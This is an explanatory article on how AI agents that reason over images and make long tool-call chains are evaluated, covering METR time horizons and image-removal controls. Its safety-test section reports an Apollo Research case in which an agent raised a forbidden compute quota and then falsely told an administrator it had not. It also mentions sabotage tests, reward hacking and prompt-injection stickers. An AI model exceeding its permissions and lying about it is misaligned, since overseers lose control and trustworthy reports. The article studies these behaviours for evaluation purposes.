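# Evaluating AI systems that reason over images and make long chains of tool calls

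## What these systems do and how they are tested

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, using outside programs called tools. Since 2025 the leading agents have taken in images as well as text, reasoned at length before acting, and used their tools hundreds or even thousands of times in a single run. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test these agents to learn what they can do and whether people can safely rely on them. Testing them has become harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

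### Reasoning, images and tools

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Early chat models began answering straight away, but a reasoning model first writes out a long stretch of intermediate working, called its chain of thought. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI says in the system card for its models o3 and o4-mini that such models learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. A system card is the report on safety tests that a company publishes with a model. Writing out the working uses more tokens, which takes more time and money. The computation a model uses while it works on a task is called test-time compute.

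A multimodal model takes in images as well as text, and sometimes sound or video. Software converts each image into tokens that the model processes alongside the words. This conversion can lose fine detail, so the model may be unable to read small print in the corner of a photograph until that corner is enlarged.

On its own, a model can only produce tokens, so it can't open a web page or run a program. The software developer Simon Willison describes tool use as the model requesting that an external tool run on its behalf and then receiving the result. According to the RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, the model generates tokens until it writes a tool call, an outside system executes the call and inserts the output into the same stream of tokens, and the model continues from there. A web search, an image crop and a mouse click are each one tool call.

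The harness detects each tool call, runs it and returns the result to the model. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say the harness includes the control loop, the sandbox in which tools run, the memory, and the logic for recovering from failed steps. The harness repeats a cycle in which the agent observes, reasons, acts and reads the result, until the agent gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

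This invented and much shortened run illustrates the cycle. A technician uploads two photographs of a water pump that hums but won't start, and asks which part is faulty. One photograph shows the open motor housing. The other shows a meter connected to the motor's capacitor, which stores charge and helps the motor turn. The meter reads 28.6 microfarads.

1. The agent finds the label on the motor too small to read and calls an image tool to crop and enlarge it.
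2. From the enlarged crop, it reads the part number CR-4410.
3. It searches the web for a service manual with that number.
4. It opens the manual, which gives the correct capacitor value as 40 microfarads, within 5 per cent.
5. It runs a line of code and finds that 28.6 is 28.5 per cent below 40.
6. It answers that the capacitor has failed.

That makes four tool calls: the crop, the search, the opened page and the calculation.

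### From o3 to day-long runs

OpenAI combined these abilities in a widely used product on 16 April 2025, when it released o3 and o4-mini. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) describes them as the company's first reasoning models able to combine all the tools in ChatGPT, including web search, Python code and image generation. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train them in both how and when to use tools. If asked how California's summer energy use would compare with the previous year's, a model could look up utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain it.

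The models could now crop, zoom in on or rotate a picture in the middle of their reasoning, then reason about the altered version. They did not need a separate specialised model to do this. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reports 95.7 per cent accuracy on V*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for visual search.

Most answers took less than a minute. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a launch press conference that the company had seen o3 make "like 600 tool calls in a row" on a hard task, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat did not identify the task or report whether o3 finished it, so the remark is evidence only of how long a run could get.

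OpenAI acknowledged three weaknesses in the models. They sometimes made redundant tool calls and image manipulations, which made their reasoning chains far too long. They still made basic perception mistakes, and misreading an image could lead to a wrong final answer even when the tool calls were sound. They could also take different visual approaches on repeated tries at the same problem, some of which led to wrong results. These weaknesses also make the models harder to evaluate, because redundant steps use up part of a test's budget, perception errors can be hard to spot when the rest of the reasoning is good, and a single run is weak evidence of how a model performs.

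Both models have since left ChatGPT, and runs have grown enormously. In September 2026 an enthusiast had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play the puzzle game Portal from screenshots and position data, and it finished in 3,336 tool calls over about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*; a month earlier, The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters* described a model that spent 16 days building one piece of software without human help. Formal experiments have stretched too. For *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), researchers set a target of 100 million tokens per task for each agent, and if an agent stopped early they resumed the session. (That total includes stored text that the agent takes in again at each step, so the amount of new writing is far smaller.)

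Models still make redundant tool calls. Armin Catovic (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, describes a randomised comparison of two models inside his company's data agent. GLM-5.2 averaged 19 tool calls per task, against 11 for Claude Opus 4.8, and in two runs it repeated the same database query 113 and 254 times, even though every call succeeded. In one case the tool returned only a 20-row preview, and the model kept repeating the query to try to get more rows. Catovic puts much of the blame on the harness, which had ambiguous tool descriptions and no guard against repetition, although Opus coped with most of the same flaws. Both the model and the harness seem to have been at fault, and a test that reported only the final answer would have revealed neither problem.

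### The parts of an evaluation

We use one invented example throughout. A maintenance company wants to know whether an agent can diagnose faulty equipment from photographs. It assembles 40 tasks like the pump one, each about a machine whose fault a technician has already found. The agent can search the web and run code, including code to crop and measure images. These tasks are much harder than the shortened pump run, and each takes about 200 tool calls. One pass through all 40 tasks therefore takes about 8,000 calls, and five passes take about 40,000.

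The example resembles real tests. *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 209 tasks built around realistic images. In some, the agent has to diagnose a hardware fault by matching visible components to technical documentation. Agents can use web search, image search, page navigation and code, with a limit of 30 turns of tool use per run. In early 2026, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, got 27.3 per cent of the answers right.

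Whoever designs such a test has to settle the same list of things.

| Part | What it is | In the equipment example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement the test should support or refute | The agent can find the faulty part from photographs |
| Tasks | Problems with set inputs and a definition of success | 40 broken machines with known faults |
| Environment | Everything the agent can reach and change | The photographs, the web, a space for running code |
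| Harness and budget | The software around the model, and the tokens, calls and time it may use | A cropping tool, a memory, room for 200 or more calls |
| Repeats | Separate attempts at the same task | Five runs per machine |
| Scorer | The rule, program, model or person that decides whether a run passed | A comparison with the technician's finding |
| Transcript reading | Study of the full record of a run | A check on how the agent reached its diagnosis |

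Terms vary between sources. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a repeat a "trial" and a scorer a "grader". It separates the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks, records them and adds up the scores. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome it produces. A booking agent may report that it has reserved a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. If the maintenance company also wanted its agent to order the spare part, the scorer would have to look for the order. A program that inspects the results of a run in this way performs a state check.

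Even a correct score doesn't explain the result. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reads transcripts partly because a failure may come from a software bug or a refusal to attempt the task, neither of which is much evidence about the agent's ability. Transcripts can also show an agent misreporting its progress or leaving out important information.

All of this affects what a score is a score *of*. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) gives a compact definition. The quantity under measurement is

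*A*(*M*, π; *D*, *I*, *E*, *H*, *B*),

the expected success rate of a model *M* that follows a protocol π (the procedure for using the model on a task), given the distribution of tasks *D*, the information *I* that the solver can see, the environment *E*, the harness *H* and the budget *B*. A measured success rate is an estimate of *A* for one particular setting of all seven. It isn't a property of the model alone. If the maintenance company doubles the token budget or swaps the cropping tool for a better one, it is measuring a different quantity, even though the name of the model at the top of the results page stays the same.

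*WebArena-Pro* (2026) is a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 web applications with text, images, audio and video. Two agents, GPT 6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, share the top score of 62.3 per cent. The best entries in the benchmark's "Generic Agent" configuration, which ran Gemini 3.1 Pro omni and Gemma4 31B, reached 30.3 per cent. These entries differ from the top two in both model and harness, so the scores don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

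### Capability tests and safety tests

A capability test measures what an agent can do. Evaluators try to get the agent's best performance by giving it better tools, instructions or budgets, which is called elicitation. A safety test checks what the agent will do when it has the choice, or what someone can make it do.

The o3 system card contains all of these. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, instructed o3 to sabotage another AI model and found that it had some ability to do so. OpenAI notes that because the instruction was explicit, the result shows o3's capability for sabotage but not whether it would attempt any unprompted. Other tests by Apollo came closer to showing what a model will do. In one, an agent had 100 credits of computing time for a job that needed more, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 anyway, and when an administrator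 asked about this, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly nudged the agent towards its goal, so the case shows that this sort of deception can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

OpenAI tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, to learn what people could make the models do. Jailbreaks that involve images need separate tests. When testers used adversarial prompts to try to get o3 to identify a person from a photograph, it handled 95 per cent of the prompts correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the older o1.

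For the equipment agent, the capability question is whether it finds the fault. The safety questions are whether it will tell a technician to open a panel that is still live, and whether it will obey a sticker that someone has put on the machine with instructions addressed to AI systems. A high score for diagnosis does not show how the agent will behave in either case, and a more capable agent could do more damage if it behaved badly.

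### Why the three abilities compound

If the agent in the pump example misreads one digit, so that CR-4410 becomes CR-4470, its search finds a genuine manual for a different motor, one that takes a 30-microfarad capacitor. The meter's reading of 28.6 is only 4.7 per cent below 30, within the 5 per cent tolerance. Although the search worked and the arithmetic is correct, the agent wrongly concludes that the capacitor is good and spends the rest of its run looking for a fault somewhere else.

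No text tool could have confirmed what the label said, because the only evidence was in the picture. A web search can establish that a CR-4470 exists, but this makes the misreading look better supported than it is. In their error analysis, Su and colleagues found that many failures likewise began with a visual misidentification, which led to wrong retrieval and unreliable tool use over many steps. In *InterLV-Search* (2026), a benchmark for searches that mix text and images, success similarly depended on finding the right visual evidence, using it to guide the search, and keeping track of the search coherently over long or branching runs.

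When an agent reasons at length, its performance also depends on how much compute it is allowed. Given enough tokens, the agent might return to the photograph, enlarge the label again and correct the digit, but with fewer tokens it might stop before then. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3's performance kept improving when the company let it think for longer. For this reason, some evaluators now plot a capability curve, which shows a system's score against the compute it was allowed, instead of reporting a single score.

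The length of the chain also matters, because the diagnosis at call 200 depends on what the agent read, chose and remembered in earlier calls, and errors can accumulate. Chen and colleagues find across the literature that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

When the three are combined, a wrong diagnosis has more possible causes. The agent may have misread the label, and may also have run out of budget before it could look again. It may have read the label correctly but lost the number when the harness trimmed its memory. A search at call 40 may have returned the wrong page. A correct diagnosis is ambiguous too, since the agent may have found a forum post about the same machine and barely used the photographs. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time and rerun the tasks, which takes 8,000 tool calls each time.

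A long run can succeed even though its later steps depend on earlier ones. Reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes, and GPT-6 Astra got through more than 3,000 calls while playing Portal. But when a jump fails in a game, the next screenshot shows it. The equipment agent may get no such signal. If it has opened the wrong manual and the reading falls within that manual's tolerance, it may see nothing that prompts it to check the label again.

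## Building tasks that are long and hard enough

A test can locate the limit of an agent's ability only if it includes some tasks the agent can do and some it can't, as Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Suppose the equipment agent diagnoses all 40 machines correctly. The maintenance company can then be 95 per cent confident that the agent would fail on fewer than about 7 per cent of similar machines. But the company doesn't know how much harder a machine would have to be before the agent failed, and it can't tell this agent from a better one that would also score 40.

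Evaluators used to be able to bracket a model's ability easily, with some tasks it almost always completed and others it rarely did. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of March 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that took skilled people under 4 minutes, and less than 10 per cent of the time on tasks that took them more than about 4 hours. The tasks ranged from 1 second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). That left plenty of room to measure more capable models, but most of it was gone within about a year.

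### How to calculate a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) drew on item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to estimate how hard each question is from who gets it right. They used human time as the measure of difficulty instead, and predicted from it whether a model would succeed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

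METR first times people on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. For times of 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 4 hours 40 minutes.

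Next, METR staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. They look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score in a way the task's author didn't intend. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which several people review before METR finalizes the scores.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

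*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A program fits *h* and *b* to the results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms to base 2, every doubling of task length counts as an equal step in difficulty, whether from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 hours to 16.

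Take a model with *b* = 0.6 and a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours. To find its 80 per cent horizon, set *p* to 0.8 and rearrange the formula. The difference log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* comes to ln(0.8/0.2)/0.6, or about 2.31. The answer is therefore 2.31 halvings below 16 hours, which is about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives these chances for tasks of other lengths:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
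|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50 per cent horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

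Nguyen and Fithian also found, across 26 AI systems, that all of a system's runs on a task ended the same way in 83 per cent of cases. The standard curve with independent runs would predict about 60 per cent. Repeated runs of a task therefore add less information than the same number of independent runs would, and more runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks.

### Why long tasks are scarce

Timing four attempts at a 16-hour task takes about 64 hours of specialist time, and failed attempts don't count toward the average time. METR's suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more after its January 2026 update (Time Horizon 1.1). Timing four attempts at each would take at least about 1,000 hours.

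METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest. The previous version had 14 long tasks, six of them with measured times. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29 per cent of tasks in the whole suite use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, because METR had no usable measurements or too few successes.

Even measured times can understate how hard a task is, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. If one engineer solves a task in 6 hours and another gives up after 10, the average uses only the 6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with failed human attempts included, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent.

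Task designers can't make a long task by stringing short ones together. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Designers must also write instructions that a newcomer can follow and a scorer that an agent can't easily exploit. In the January update, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scorer had errors.

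The maintenance company has already done some of this work. Its technicians have found the faults, and its job records may show how long each repair took. But those times include fetching a ladder and waiting for the machine to cool, and the technician may have known the machine for ten years. To get a time comparable with the agent's task, the company would have to give the photographs to a technician who had never seen the machine and time the work.

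### When the tasks run out

The January update shows how much a few more long tasks can help.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 95% interval for that horizon | 1.8 to 21 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

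METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of tasks and runs at random from the existing ones, with some repeated and some left out, then refits the curve, and does this many times. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

The change of tasks also accounts for part of the apparent acceleration in horizons. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new suite, about a fifth shorter than on the old one. METR thinks the two suites differ probably because the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

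Models then reached the limit of what the larger suite could measure, too. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR as calling this "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", and adds that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

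A simplified calculation shows why five tasks are too few. If all five take a person exactly 16 hours, *b* is fixed at 0.6, and every other task is ignored, a model that solves two of them has a horizon of about 10 hours. Solving three raises the horizon to about 26 hours, and solving four raises it to about 79. If the model solves all five, the estimate has no upper limit, because a longer horizon always fits the results better. One task with a faulty scorer could therefore triple the estimate. In the real fit, the shorter tasks make the curve more stable, but they can't show where a model begins to fail if it passes nearly all of them.

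Analysis choices also matter more when there are so few failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less.

Having too few tasks can also distort results in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on the suite's 2 to 4 hour tasks, but that there were only six of them, mostly from cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in hacking skills. If so, the zero reflects the tasks' subject more than their length, and a developer could raise its model's horizon just by training on such contests.

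In early 2026, a METR researcher argued in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents would probably succeed more than half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks that could measure this.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues produced a harder set of new tasks with checkable answers. In November, they reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

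The 27-hour horizon is slightly above the researcher's forecast of 24 hours, though a model still fails half the time at its horizon. Growth is fast, but it isn't clearly a new acceleration. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two estimates in Time Horizon 1.1, which were 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Comparing the 27 hours with the "at least 16 hours" of May gives an unreliable doubling time of eight or nine months, because the May figure was a minimum and the two come from different sets of tasks. A horizon also depends on how many tokens the model may use, so a fair comparison has to keep the token budget the same as well.

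According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, people would need far longer for the added tasks than for those in the original suite. That length is again an estimate, and the longer the tasks get, the more a time horizon measured in hours depends on someone's judgement of how long the work would take.

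### Tasks that a program can't score

Developers can most easily train models by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Automatically scored suites also need answers that a program can check, so they concentrate on the kind of work that has improved fastest. A horizon measured on them may therefore overstate what models can do in other work.

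METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which is part of AI research and has no answer key. METR's researchers scored the evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. A design can be much better than last year's and still not be good enough to use, so counting useful designs is a coarse measure. The count would stay at zero while designs improved from hopeless to nearly adequate, then jump. Scoring each design on a scale would show progress sooner, but an expert has to read every design, and two experts may disagree about what makes an evaluation good.

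Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

Nathan Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or endanger people. In *Against the METR graph*, he objects that the tasks are contrived, and METR's own paper lists several ways in which they differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to make good use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes.

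METR largely accepts this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and says that agents did worse on the messier ones. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic scorer. METR advises comparing a horizon with what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, not with what an employee who knows the project could do. It also says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. On this point, Witkin disagrees less with METR's stated conclusions than with what other people read into the chart.

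His second objection is that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers. METR says they are skilled professionals and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which suggests they are competent but not that they are typical. If they work faster than most engineers, the tasks will look shorter and so will the models' horizons. Their unfamiliarity with the projects has the opposite effect, and METR thinks its times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert who does it every day.

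ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A reported 16 hours could then really be 7 or 37. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same.

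This defence fails if the error changes with the difficulty of the task. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would look shorter than they should relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data. Without that data, Witkin's objection is a good reason to distrust any exact number of hours and a weaker reason to distrust the trend. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the paper's authors has explained why he thinks its central findings survive such criticism.

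Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, question the formula's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 systems, and estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks based on which systems had solved it. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes.

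On METR's chart, a move from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases, but Nguyen and Fithian find that the first was much easier. Their estimates differ most from METR's for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. METR's researchers had already tried flexible curves without improving on the straight line, but they had fitted a separate curve to each system. Nguyen and Fithian's shared curve predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures.

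They don't dispute the exponential growth, and on METR's software tasks human time strongly predicts success overall. They also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. The chart may therefore rank systems well even where its unit is misleading.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight line will continue for newly built, longer tasks. If another flat stretch begins at 20 hours, a small improvement in a model would look like an enormous gain in its horizon, while a steep stretch would hide real progress. Their data end with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so they don't show which of these, if either, applies to the November tasks.

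### Beyond text and code

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where the agent works mainly with text and code. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 27-hour horizon on software is therefore weak evidence of how well the equipment agent will handle a day's worth of photographs.

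For tasks that involve images, the time a human needs may be a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure there. The same problem could arise in tasks about broken machines. A technician may spot a hairline crack in ten seconds that the agent misses however long it looks, but might need a whole afternoon to compare 50 parts lists, which the agent can do in minutes.

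Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method can replace time with any outside measure of a task that has a clear meaning and predicts which tasks the AI will fail. The maintenance company could sort its 40 machines by the size of the smallest detail an agent must see to find the fault, from a missing cover down to a single digit on a worn label. If success falls steadily as the details shrink, the company has a useful scale and can add machines with smaller details when the agent starts to pass every task. If the agent does just as well on the smallest details, either its vision isn't limiting its performance or it has found the answer without the photograph.

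## Making images count and tracing where a run went wrong

A task that includes a photograph may not test whether an agent can interpret images. A pump that hums but won't start often has a bad capacitor, and an agent that has learned this can name the faulty part without looking at either picture. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers say it measures. The maintenance company wants to know whether the agent can find faults from photographs, and a well-informed guess is no evidence of that, even if it would help a technician.

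### Taking the picture away

The simplest check is to run the same tasks again without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks of image and video questions. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal scores, and tended to keep the most on medical questions. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat both the leading multimodal models and human radiologists.

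Without the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic problems. It scored 48 per cent, against 76 per cent with the images, so it kept 63 per cent of its score. Some of that is luck, because each question has four options and random guessing would score 25 per cent. Counting only the part above chance, GPT-5.1 kept 23 points out of 51, or 45 per cent. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

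Models can answer without looking at the image because the wording contains clues, or because they already know the subject. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes how to find the clues by training a model on the text of part of the test, without images, and scoring it on the rest. On two benchmarks that generate their questions from templates, this training raised the model's score without images by 17.9 and 13.1 points. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, the training helped little, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without the image. MMMU depends heavily on knowledge, which probably explains most of GPT-4o's score. Designers can rewrite or delete questions with telltale wording, but this won't stop a model from answering other questions from what it already knows.

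The answer options can also reveal the correct answer. For a Polish benchmark, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) adds a control that keeps the image and the options but removes the question, to check whether a model can still pick the right option without it.

Careful design can make blind scores very low. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about things people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 per cent with the images and videos and 6.6 per cent without them. People scored 93.1 per cent. Models had to write their own answers rather than choose from options, and reviewers rejected about 85 per cent of the 3,466 drafted tasks. Most of the blind successes were guesses at questions with two possible answers. Only 4 of the 522 tasks were answered correctly on all three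 blind attempts.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they hadn't supplied, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. An evaluator who screens a test with a "please guess" prompt will therefore miss some of the questions that a model can answer without the image. Removing the image and leaving the prompt unchanged is safer.

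A real harness might also fail to attach a photograph, and the equipment agent might then invent a meter reading and spend 200 calls acting on it. The company could test for this by including a few machines with the photographs missing and passing the agent only if it asks for them. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for plans in cases where they lacked the visual evidence they needed. GPT-5 declined 89 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 16 per cent.

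Deleting every question that a model can answer without the image creates a new distortion. Asadi and colleagues removed any question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. The models' ranking changed on two of them. But if three models guess independently among five options, luck alone will remove about 49 per cent of the questions. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with the images, which is worse than random guessing. The cleaning had probably left many questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

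Even a test that depends on its images can mislead an evaluator about why a model improved. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained copies of a small model on geometry problems. Training with the real diagrams raised the model's score by 0.238, and training with no diagrams raised it by 0.137, more than half as much. Both gains were small when the final test left out the diagrams. So the copy trained without diagrams needed them at test time to use a skill it can't have learned from them. It may have become better at reasoning about geometry without getting better at reading diagrams.

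### Swapping the picture or describing it

A sensible agent may refuse to go on if a photograph is missing, so the company could swap the photograph instead of removing it. For example, it could replace the pump's meter photograph, which shows 28.6 microfarads, with one that shows 39.8, and leave everything else the same. The capacitor would then be within tolerance, so the correct diagnosis would change. If the agent still blames the capacitor, the photograph isn't determining its answer.

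A third control is to replace the photographs with an accurate written description, such as "The label reads CR-4410. The meter reads 28.6 microfarads." If the agent fails with the photographs but succeeds with the description, it probably had trouble reading the facts from the images. The writer has to describe only what is visible, because "the capacitor reads low" gives the agent part of the diagnosis.

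This is easy for a label but hard for a hairline crack, because a writer who mentions the crack has already done the difficult part, which is noticing it. Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish images whose facts can be transcribed into text from scenes like the parked cars, where the viewer must infer something the picture doesn't show. If a description included the width of the gap, the parking question would require only subtraction.

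### The equipment agent's three scores

Suppose the company runs all 40 machines under three conditions and gets these results:

| What the agent receives | Machines solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 12 | 30% |
| Written descriptions instead | 22 | 55% |
| Neither | 4 | 10% |

The agent does 20 points better with photographs than with neither photographs nor descriptions, which suggests that it gets useful information from the pictures. Replacing the photographs with descriptions adds another 25 points, so it probably also misses or misreads a good deal. The agent fails on 45 per cent of the machines even with the descriptions, so something other than reading the photographs must be going wrong, unless the descriptions left out something important. If the company paid only for better vision, the agent might still fail on nearly half the machines.

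It is tempting to treat these figures as slices of a pie: 10 per cent from background knowledge, 20 from sight, 25 lost to poor sight and 45 lost to everything else. They do add up to 100, but only because we subtracted each score from the next. The machines behind them may not line up. To see this, the company has to compare the conditions machine by machine:

| | Solved with descriptions | Failed with descriptions |
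|---|---|---|
| **Solved with photographs** | 10 | 2 |
| **Failed with photographs** | 12 | 16 |

When written descriptions replaced the photographs, the agent got 12 machines right that it had previously got wrong, and two wrong that it had previously got right. Perhaps those two photographs showed a scorch mark that the descriptions left out. If the agent did equally well with either, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably real.

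The four machines that the agent solved without photographs may not be among the 12 it solved with them, because images can also make a model do worse. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested the model GLM-5.2 with an added component for reading images. Images raised its score by 24.4 points on questions about spatial relations but lowered it by 14.1 points on questions about which of two surfaces reflects more light. On questions with several images, having the images raised its score by only 1.8 points overall. One reason was that 44.5 per cent of its responses contained no answer that the scorer could read, compared with 1.7 per cent when it had no images. The model may have lost points this way even when it correctly saw what was in the images.

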